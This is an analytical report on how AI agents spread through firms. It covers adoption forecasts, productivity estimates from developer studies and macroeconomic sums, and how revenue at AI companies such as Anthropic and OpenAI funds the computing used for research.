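Firms regularly take on new employees without decades of reorganisation. A new accountant reads the files, asks questions and is useful within months. An agent with a person's full abilities should be easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up whatever other agents there had learned. Hiring a person is also risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas they would already know what to expect from a copy of an agent that has done the job well.

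If capable agents would spread that easily, slow uptake shows that today's agents lack something important. This may be the ability to learn on the job, which Patel points out that models lack. On this view, talk of slow diffusion is an excuse for products that aren't good enough yet. Uptake would stay low and flat until agents acquire the missing abilities, then rise steeply.

The analogy is weakest on responsibility. An accountant can lose her licence or her job, and that threat is part of why an employer trusts her with the books. Her employer also knows how to supervise her, because firms have supervised people for centuries. The firm would still be answerable for the mistakes of an equally skilled agent, and the law on who pays is new. Even so, an agent that worked exactly as a person does would fit into the firm's existing procedures, so the firm would have little need to redesign them.

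The evidence supports both views, for different kinds of work. Agents still fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a studio that doesn't use them for finished animation is probably right about their ability. But OpenAI's staff rely on Codex far more than its business customers do, even though both can use the same products. Agents' limited ability explains little of the remaining gap in software, where they are already good, but in most other work it probably explains more than Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests.

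This disagreement also affects how people use the word "agent". *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the so-called year of agents would more likely take a decade, meaning agents that one could treat as an employee or intern. The day before, Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents under a looser definition. Both could be right, since tools that meet the looser definition can spread quickly even if agents that can replace an employee are still years away.

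### What forecasters have predicted, and how it turned out

Firms' own six-month expectations in the Census survey have the best record of any adoption forecast:

| Firms asked in | Expected to use AI within six months | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (narrow question) | About 9% | In line with expectations by the end of June |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 21.5% and 21.8% in July |
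| Spring 2026 | At most 23% | 24.2% to 25.0% in October and November |

The 2025 row comes from the Federal Reserve (2026). An earlier forecast was probably close too. In early 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI use by U.S. businesses small but growing rapidly*, the Bureau's survey pointed to 6.6 per cent by early autumn. A straight line between EIG's figures for January 2024 and September 2025 gives about 6.8 per cent for September 2024. In the most recent forecast, firms underestimated their future AI use by one or two points, which fits the faster growth since May. If expected use rises well above 25 per cent, that would be an early sign of further acceleration. These forecasts are little guide to 2030 because they cover only the next six months.

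The OECD expects that, without further government support, about 45 per cent of all firms and more than 80 per cent of large firms will use AI in 2030, according to Kommersant. WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026) reports that the OECD's announcement describes uptake among large firms as nearly 80 per cent higher than the average. Innovation Post's *AI, per l'OCSE il divario tra grandi imprese e PMI durerà* (2026) warns that this is a relative gap, not a share of firms. The two 80 per cent figures are easy to confuse, but they are consistent, because 1.8 × 45 is 81.

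The OECD's path from 20.3 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2030 implies a speed of about 0.23 a year, assuming a ceiling of 100 per cent. That is less than half the American speed since November 2025. The American curve gives 71 per cent in October 2030 with the same ceiling and 53 per cent with a ceiling of 60 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the OECD figure covers many countries and leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff. Unless American growth slows soon, the OECD figure looks too low for the United States. Surveys of executives' hopes, such as Deloitte's on plans for 2030, are too high.

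Longer-range forecasts disagree far more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, treats AI capability and deployment as separate things to forecast. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy them. The 69-year gap between those dates suggests that researchers expect slow deployment, but Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of one question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. A year earlier, the median date for full automation had been 2164. Because that forecast moved by 48 years between the two surveys, it is mainly useful as a measure of uncertainty.

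Forecasts of the technology have done better than forecasts of its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario called "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call its technical predictions eerily accurate. They say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change, which he has conceded. One scenario can't establish a rule, but it is a reason to widen the range for adoption more than the range for capability. Sarma and colleagues add that few forecasts in the field are old enough to check, so nobody can yet say which method deserves the most trust.

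### Observations that would favour one view

The fast view and the slow view make different predictions for the next year or two:

| What to watch | Favours fast spread | Favours slow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American firms using AI in October 2027 | Above 35%, and still speeding up | 31% or less |
| Share of American firms using agents in October 2027 | Near 14% | Near 6% |
| McKinsey's smaller organisations | The share scaling agents climbs well above 22% | The share stays at 22% for another year |
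| The months after a much better model appears | Use jumps even at firms that changed nothing else | Use rises only where managers retrain staff and redesign work |
| High-stakes work, such as insurance claims | Agents settle cases without approval | Agents still only draft decisions for people to sign |
| Time between agents passing realistic tests in a field and most firms there using them | Months | Many years |

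A low reading in the first row could mean either a low ceiling or slow spread, which are hard to tell apart this early. The last row is the most informative because it helps separate agents' lack of ability from organisations' slowness to adopt them. Suppose agents reach a strict pass rate of 90 per cent on accountants' month-end work in 2027. If most accountancy firms use them for that work by 2029, lack of ability had been holding back uptake. If most still don't by 2035, even though agents cost less than staff, the obstacles lie in the firms and the rules around them. Forecasters can't run this test for a field until agents reach such a pass rate, so they should record the date when that happens and measure uptake from then.

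## Converting adoption into productivity

An analyst who gives her monthly sales report to an agent saves 2.7 of the four hours it used to take, after checking and rework. That is two-thirds of the time for the task but only 1.7 per cent of a 160-hour working month. Her output rises by 1.7 per cent only if she spends the saved time on equally valuable work. If she spends it in longer meetings, the firm has no measurable gain.

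### The standard sum

To get from savings on single tasks to a gain for a whole economy, economists weight each task by its share of total costs:

productivity gain = labour share × share of wages that pays for affected tasks × share of that work done with AI × saving on that work

The labour share is the part of all income that goes to workers and not to the owners of capital. With invented but plausible numbers, the sum goes as follows:

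1. Tasks that AI can help with account for 20 per cent of wages. If the labour share is 60 per cent, they make up 12 per cent of all costs.
2. People use AI for 40 per cent of that work, or 4.8 per cent of all costs.
3. AI saves 30 per cent on the work it is used for, which comes to 1.44 per cent of all costs.

Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 1.4 per cent. In the standard model, output per worker can eventually rise by 2.4 per cent (1.44 ÷ a labour share of 0.6), because firms buy more equipment when each worker gets more out of it. The American labour share has been falling, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). With that share, total factor productivity would rise by 1.3 per cent.

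The 1.4 per cent is a single rise in the level of productivity, though people often misread it as yearly growth. If AI takes ten years to reach 40 per cent of the affected work, productivity grows 0.14 percentage points a year faster during that decade.

The calculation should also use the share of work, not the share of firms that use AI. In November 2025, for example, only 12 per cent of American workers used generative AI on the job every day. Using 12 per cent instead of 40 gives a gain of about 0.4 per cent. The saving should be net of the cost of tokens, checking, rework and uncaught errors. For the sales report, the net saving is $142 of the $240 cost, or 59 per cent, well below the percentage of time the agent itself saves.

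Because the inputs multiply, modest disagreements about each produce a large disagreement about the total. A pessimist might agree that 20 per cent of wages pays for affected tasks, but expect people to use AI for 25 per cent of that work and save 20 per cent. The resulting gain is 0.6 per cent. An optimist who puts the same three figures at 40, 60 and 50 per cent gets 7.2 per cent, which is twelve times as much, though none of the optimist's inputs is more than two and a half times the pessimist's.

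### Why published estimates differ

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He put the rise in total factor productivity at no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Anthropic, in its January 2026 report, started from an estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to American labour productivity growth every year for a decade. Put into the same form, the two look like this:

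| | Example above | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all wages that pays for work done with AI | 8% | 4.6% | About 8% |
| Saving on that work | 30% | 27% | Work goes 9 to 12 times as fast |
| Labour share | 60% | About 53% | 60% |
| Rise in total factor productivity | 1.4% | 0.7% over ten years | About 11% over ten years |

The last column is a reconstruction. With a labour share of 60 per cent, labour productivity growth of 1.8 points a year corresponds to a rise of about 11 per cent in total factor productivity after ten years. The reported speeds then imply that AI-assisted work accounts for about 8 per cent of wages, the same share as in the invented example, so nearly the whole gap between 1.4 and 11 per cent comes from the difference in the saving.

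Anthropic's method assumes that people do more of a task as it gets faster, so that total spending on the task stays the same. A ninefold speed-up then counts as a saving of about 220 per cent (the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2). If people only did the old amount of work in less time, the saving couldn't exceed 100 per cent of the original time. The ninefold speed-up would count as 89 per cent, and the gain over ten years would shrink from 11 to about 4 per cent. A firm may well want more software, but it is doubtful that it wants nine times as many sales reports.

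The speeds are uncertain because Claude estimated how long each task would take a person alone and how long it took with AI. The result also depends on which tasks are counted. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a sample of a million conversations. The estimate would have been roughly 5 percentage points a year if it had included every task that appeared at least 15 times. Anthropic chose the cut-off of 200 because it reproduced the earlier figure of 1.8, so the agreement between the two reports doesn't confirm the estimate.

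Anthropic then allowed for failure by multiplying each saving by Claude's success rate on the task. The estimate fell from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year using data from the chat product, and to 1.0 using data from the developer interface. These figures are still slightly high because they ignore the cost of failed attempts. Each rejected sales report, for example, costs the analyst's firm $10 in tokens and $30 in checking time.

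Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. He based his estimate of labour cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, and his assumption that firms would find AI worthwhile for 23 per cent of exposed tasks within ten years on a study of computer vision. Agents now do work that neither source covered. But even if firms used AI for 60 per cent of the exposed tasks and saved 40 per cent of the labour costs on them, his method would give a productivity gain of only about 2.6 per cent. He also thought his original estimate of 0.7 per cent was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and to judge, and he preferred a figure a little over half a per cent.

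### Steps that stay slow

The standard calculation adds up productivity gains across tasks as if each task could speed up independently. But most products require a chain of steps, and the slow steps limit the whole chain.

Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the time needed to get a new feature to customers, and an agent makes that step ten times as fast. The other steps take as long as before, so the whole process takes 77.5 per cent of the original time (75 + 2.5) and runs 29 per cent faster (1 ÷ 0.775 = 1.29). Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 33 per cent. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after a computer designer who applied it to processors.

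The limit loosens as agents take over more of the chain:

| Share of the process that becomes ten times as fast | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Automating the last tenth of a chain of work adds more speed than automating the first nine-tenths. A straight-line forecast from today's small gains will therefore be too low if agents go on to cover the whole chain. But a large gain on one step doesn't carry through in full to the end product, so forecasts that assume it does will be too high.

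Having an agent do consecutive steps also reduces the time people spend checking its work. Suppose a job has four one-hour steps, and an agent does each in six minutes but a person needs 20 minutes to check it. With a check after every step, the job takes 104 minutes instead of 240. With a single 20-minute check at the end, it takes 44. This works only if the agent is reliable enough for one check to suffice, so a small rise in reliability on each step can more than double the speed of the whole job.

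The 29 per cent figure assumes that people who no longer write code can move to the slow steps. Often they can't do so quickly, or at all. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Below one, the inputs complement each other, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can contribute. Above one, workers can shift towards whatever AI does best.

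Anthropic recalculated its estimate of 1.8 points a year using different elasticities of substitution between tasks within an occupation. At 0.5, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and to 0.8 (chat) or 0.6 (developer interface) after allowing for failed tasks. At 1.5, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. A low elasticity limits the gain because doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. The teacher in Anthropic's example prepares lessons faster with AI but spends just as long with her pupils. Nobody has measured this elasticity across the economy, and raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 roughly triples the estimate.

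### Developers with and without AI

Software offers the best evidence on how far task savings survive the chain, since agents are furthest along there and developers leave detailed records.

METR ran the most careful early experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

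That result is out of date as a measure of speed, but the 39-point gap between perceived and measured effects still matters for every survey that asks people how much time AI saves them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a more recent case with the same pattern. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

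METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both uncertainty ranges include no change, from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

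METR calls these data very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is, mainly because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. More developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another and couldn't say how long either had taken. All of these problems except the last probably make AI look less useful than it is. The problems will get worse as agents improve, so clean experiments of this kind may never give an up-to-date answer.

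*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told his engineers to double the number of pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review) they got accepted within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

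Output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise came from other changes at the company. After removing their effect, He and colleagues estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level made developers 1.46 times as productive. If developers worked the same hours, AI cut the time per pull request by about 32 per cent, close to the 30 per cent in the worked example.

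The true effect could well be smaller. Averaged over all the months since adoption, the gain was 42 per cent using the researchers' basic method, but 14 and 18 per cent using two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. Neither of the smaller estimates was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods attribute gains from AI to the passage of time. They also regard the company as a best case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

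The gain came slowly and only through practice. Developers submitted about 12 per cent more work when they first used AI, around 1.5 times as much after three months and about twice as much after nine. Announcing the target made little difference by itself. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Gains were large in code repositories created since 2022 (44 per cent) and small and uncertain in older ones (12 per cent). Old code may limit the gains from agents, as factories built around drive shafts limited the gains from electric motors. But newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, which could explain some of the difference.

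Code review became a bottleneck at the company, which handled 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19. People also increasingly approved changes without a comment. The company therefore eased the bottleneck partly by automating review and partly by reviewing less closely. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but a flaw that makes the code harder to maintain in 2028 would not show up in that measure.

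Nobody pays for pull requests, however. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further down the chain for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This table gives output after adopting all three generations of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been:

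| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues calculate that an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage would explain this decline. Anthropic's estimate dropped by half at an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.25, even if a step that makes up a quarter of the costs became unlimited and free, total output would rise by only about 10 per cent if people put the same effort as before into everything else (0.75 to the power of −1/3 is 1.10).

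A count of releases may understate the gain, because a monthly release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. But the study also measured how much people used the software. New apps multiplied on Apple's App Store and in the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied, and more apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or customers are slow to discover them. The data don't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the developer already knows who the customer is and agents may do more good.

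A third group of researchers found a much smaller effect in *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026). They trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,097 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. Most AI-written code must have replaced code that people would have written anyway. The 3.6 per cent is an average that includes developers who barely used AI, so it is a better guide to a whole industry than the figures from Demirer and colleagues, which describe the effect on developers who adopt it.

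The studies agree that agents raise productivity. A reasonable estimate for software in 2026 is that a committed user produces 1.2 to 1.5 times as much reviewed code, with a smaller increase in finished products. Estimates for other sectors should start lower because agents are weaker there.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries about their own firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped run the surveys, which gave executives more reason to answer than they would have had if a consultancy had asked. Most of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had not changed the number of employees.

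The survey answers are weaker evidence of no effect than they seem. In the standard calculation, a firm where people already do 40 per cent of the affected work with AI becomes 1.4 per cent more productive. Few executives could notice a gain that small, because sales per employee can move by several per cent in a year when prices change or a contract is lost. The survey does rule out large gains being common. If even a quarter of firms had become 10 per cent more productive, far more than one executive in nine would have seen some effect.

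The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and American ones expect 2.25 per cent. The first figure matches the result of the worked sum only by coincidence. They also expect output to rise by 0.8 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, so nearly half of the predicted gain comes from having fewer staff. Employees in the United States, asked the same questions, expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. Executives in other surveys have predicted reorganisation badly, so the 1.4 per cent is useful mainly as a rough guide to scale. It amounts to about half a point of extra productivity growth a year, as predicted by people who know their firms from the inside and tend to be optimistic.

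McKinsey's surveys show no sign of a quick payoff from agents either. In 2026, 37 per cent of respondents said AI had some effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before, although the share of large organisations scaling agents had risen by 13 percentage points. Profit is an imperfect measure of productivity, since competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers.

Company accounts provide evidence that doesn't rely on opinions. Yu and colleagues compared their scores for AI use with the finances of S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2025. They found no significant link between AI use and either revenue per employee or capital spending. Profit margins followed a J shape, lower at companies in the early stages of adoption and higher at those with AI deep in their business. The researchers do not claim that AI use caused this pattern. The heaviest users are mostly technology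 companies, and a company with high margins can more easily afford to rebuild itself around AI.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists who expect large gains use the productivity J-curve, a term from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, to explain why so few have appeared. National statistics count most complementary investment as a cost and hardly any of it as output, so they leave out most of what a firm builds while it prepares for a new technology.

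A hypothetical firm of 100 people has sales of $20 million, or $200,000 per head. It takes five people off their normal work for a year to clean up records, rewrite procedures and train colleagues. Sales fall to $19 million, and measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, because the five people's work is valuable but isn't counted as output. The next year the five return to their jobs and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 8 per cent. Sales per head reach $216,000, nearly 14 per cent more than the year before, which overstates the 8 per cent improvement because the comparison is with a year of reduced sales.

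The latest American figures neither confirm nor contradict this account. The Tribune reports that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9 per cent over the quarter itself. Growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), an article in the Polish business daily Parkiet, gives the Bureau's revised figures as 3.2 per cent for 2024 and 2.3 per cent for 2025.

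Productivity growth has thus slowed while AI use has spread. Of these years, 2024 had the fastest growth, yet fewer than 5 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services when it began. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019, and some commentators cite this as evidence of an AI boom. But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the disruption of the pandemic.

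The slowdown in productivity growth from 3.2 to 2.1 per cent could be the dip in the J-curve. For the dip to explain all of it, American workers would have had to spend about an extra 1.1 per cent of their time on uncounted preparation compared with 2024. That is about 26 minutes of every 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those whose employers don't use AI. This is possible, but nobody has measured such a shift, and ordinary fluctuations can also explain the slowdown.

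The direct effect of AI is so far too small to detect in the productivity statistics. If people do 12 per cent of the affected work with AI, the standard calculation gives a total gain of 0.4 per cent, or little more than 0.1 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises its data by more than that. In March 2026 it cut its figures for hours worked between the spring of 2024 and the autumn of 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised the productivity growth rate since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. It later revised productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. A preliminary figure for one quarter is therefore not enough to show whether the upturn of the J-curve has begun.

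The J-curve can't be refuted if its defenders can always say that the dip isn't over, but it can be tested by naming the firms and setting a date. Yu and colleagues have already listed the large companies that had AI at the centre of their business in 2025. If revenue per employee at those companies has not grown faster by 2029 than at similar companies that held back, the J-curve will have failed where it was most likely to hold. Four years is short compared with the time electric power took to raise productivity, but these firms did not have to wait for old equipment to wear out, as factories with steam engines did.

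A second test can be run now. The theory depends on hidden investment, so firms that use AI and report no gain should be spending heavily on training, data and redesign. If a survey found that most of them had spent almost nothing, there would be no hidden investment to pay off later, and the simpler explanation would be that their staff use AI for an hour or two a week on tasks that matter little. The finding that few organisations have redesigned their processes, while most add agents to existing ones, is already some evidence for this explanation.

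The effect would show up in national productivity figures only if it became large. If American executives are right that AI will raise productivity by 2.25 per cent over three years, annual growth would rise by about 0.75 points, which would be noticeable in a three-year average but not in a single quarter. The rise should also begin in the industries that use AI most, such as information and professional services. If growth rose just as much in construction and restaurants, the cause would have to be something other than AI.

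## Tracing how wider use changes AI capability

AI has had too small an effect on American productivity to show up in the statistics, but customers already pay AI companies enough to finance much of the work on the next models. Developers also learn from watching their products in use, and incidents can lead them to halt work on new models. Revenue is the easiest of these influences on capability growth to measure and almost certainly the largest.

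### What customers pay

Fast-growing companies often report a run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic had to publish before selling shares on the stock market in November. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks lawsuits and penalties. The figure is also consistent with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

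OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so its figures come from leaks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed the third-quarter figure to one unnamed person. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion in September, which leaves $4.2 billion for July and August together. Monthly revenue would have had to stay at about its spring level for two months and then nearly triple.

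EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a run rate that fits the quarterly figure much better, so $50 billion is the safer number. It isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's $81 billion, because the two companies have counted revenue differently. For example, Anthropic's includes the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Claude.

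The cloud companies' own spending is better documented, because they announce their plans to shareholders. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the 2026 investments of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at more than 7,300 billion Swedish kronor, or about $720 billion. Some of that money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Adding Anthropic's computing bill to this total would count some spending twice, because Anthropic rents much of its computing from the same companies.

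### How much of the money reaches research

Anthropic's prospectus is the clearest source on how the company spends its customers' money. This table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last row is the publication's own estimate, and the true amounts are probably somewhat higher.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
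|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| Computing, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Training, research and the company's own use | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

Revenue grew fourteenfold, but spending on computing for research grew only about fivefold. In early 2025 Anthropic spent two dollars on computing for every dollar it earned, and investors paid the difference. A year later it spent 55 cents. Much of the new revenue therefore replaced investors' money instead of buying more chips.

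Expected revenue matters as much as revenue already received. Anthropic reserves most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when it ordered the chips it used in early 2026, its sales were a small fraction of what they became. OpenAI depends even more on investors' expectations. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so revenue covered about half of its costs.

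Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its operating loss, the loss from running the business, was $693 million. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of the net loss was an accounting charge rather than money spent, and that it arose because investors' convertible notes gained value along with the company.

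Most of the revenue growth probably came from existing customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, meaning that the same customers now spend $900 for every $100 they spent a year earlier, after allowing for those who left. Research funding therefore depends more on how heavily customers use AI than on how many use it, so surveys that count adopters are a poor guide to developers' budgets.

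### Two models of the loop

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). "Compute" is the field's word for computing power. Davidson measures progress by effective compute, which has three factors:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × efficiency of the software

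In the model, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which attracts more investment. AI also takes over part of the research on chips and software, which improves both. With more spending and better chips and software, the next round starts with more effective compute. Tasks that AI can't yet do slow each round, because doing more of the automated tasks is a poor substitute for them. Davidson's median estimate was about three years from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

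The estimate depends heavily on how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs, which nobody knows. The phrase "could readily do" also leaves out most of the delays that firms face when they adopt agents. If those delays last, revenue could lag far behind capability even if the model's path for capability is right.

In Davidson's model, spending follows a set path that steepens once AI becomes impressive. In *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2025), an imaginary planner who can foresee AI's effects instead divides the economy's output between consumption, ordinary equipment, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over the long run. Spending therefore runs ahead of revenue, as it has at Anthropic and OpenAI.

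With its default settings, GATE calculates an optimal level of investment far above what companies actually spend. Investors may doubt that the gains will come, or may expect competitors to capture them. The model may also exaggerate the gains. GATE is more useful for finding which assumptions would justify a given level of spending than for predicting next year's spending.

The two models also differ on what would happen if agents stopped spreading. A planner like GATE's would keep investing unless the stall changed its expectations, whereas real lenders and shareholders often judge future sales by current ones.

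### From revenue to research computing

A forecaster can convert revenue growth into growth in computing for research in a few steps. The figures below are annual rates for Anthropic. The starting point for computing comes from Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, which puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

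| | Third quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2027 | Basis for the 2027 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $68 billion | $204 billion | Assumption: it triples |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 59 cents | 50 cents | Assumption: it returns to about the level of spring 2026 |
| Spending on computing | $40 billion | $102 billion | Result |
| Share for training, research and own use | 66% | 66% | Assumption: same as in the first half of 2026 |
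| Spending on that share | $26 billion | $67 billion | Result |
| Price of computing (2026 = 1) | 1 | 1.2 | Assumption: scarcity outweighs better chips |
| Computing for training and research (2026 = 1) | 1 | 2.1 | Result |

A tripling of revenue only about doubles the computing available for research. If revenue instead kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would rise 4.7-fold in a year and research computing would rise 3.3-fold. The price of computing matters almost as much. If better chips made computing 25 per cent cheaper, a tripling of revenue would buy 3.4 times as much.

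Anthropic's contracts support the slower path. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals will together cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), about $70 billion of the company's commitments is due within 12 months. That is close to the $66 billion or so it would spend over the year if its annual rate of spending rose steadily from $40 billion to $102 billion.

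Estimating capability from computing also requires assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a similar improvement in what models can do, and that software keeps improving at its past rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so software alone multiplies effective compute by 2.8 a year. If research computing also grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's total spending has, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes about 11 months. At the 2.1-fold growth in the example, it takes about 15 months.

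These figures rest on the assumptions that Anthropic represents the whole frontier and that the largest training runs keep the same share of research computing. Software progress also needs computing for experiments, so a cut in computing would probably slow software progress too. The gap between 11 and 15 months is therefore a low estimate of the slowdown.

### Memory chips and electricity

Extra money raises capability only if someone can make more chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Micron estimates that this memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage. A new plant takes years to build. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

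Suppose developers' budgets triple in a year but memory makers can supply only enough for twice as many chips. Prices then rise by half (3 ÷ 2 = 1.5), and the extra money that doesn't buy more chips goes to suppliers. Something like this may be happening. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026), an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports that the price of renting AI chips at short notice had risen more than 40 per cent from its February low. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11 an hour for each, roughly twice the short-notice price.

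The essay predicts that prices will keep rising, because a better model earns more from the same chip. A chip that could do the work of a software engineer would be worth over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its rent. The essay was written under a self-imposed two-hour limit, and a large supply of artificial engineers would surely lower what each one earns. But Anthropic's accounts support the prediction for now. In the third quarter, customers wanted more than the company's booked computing could supply, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70.

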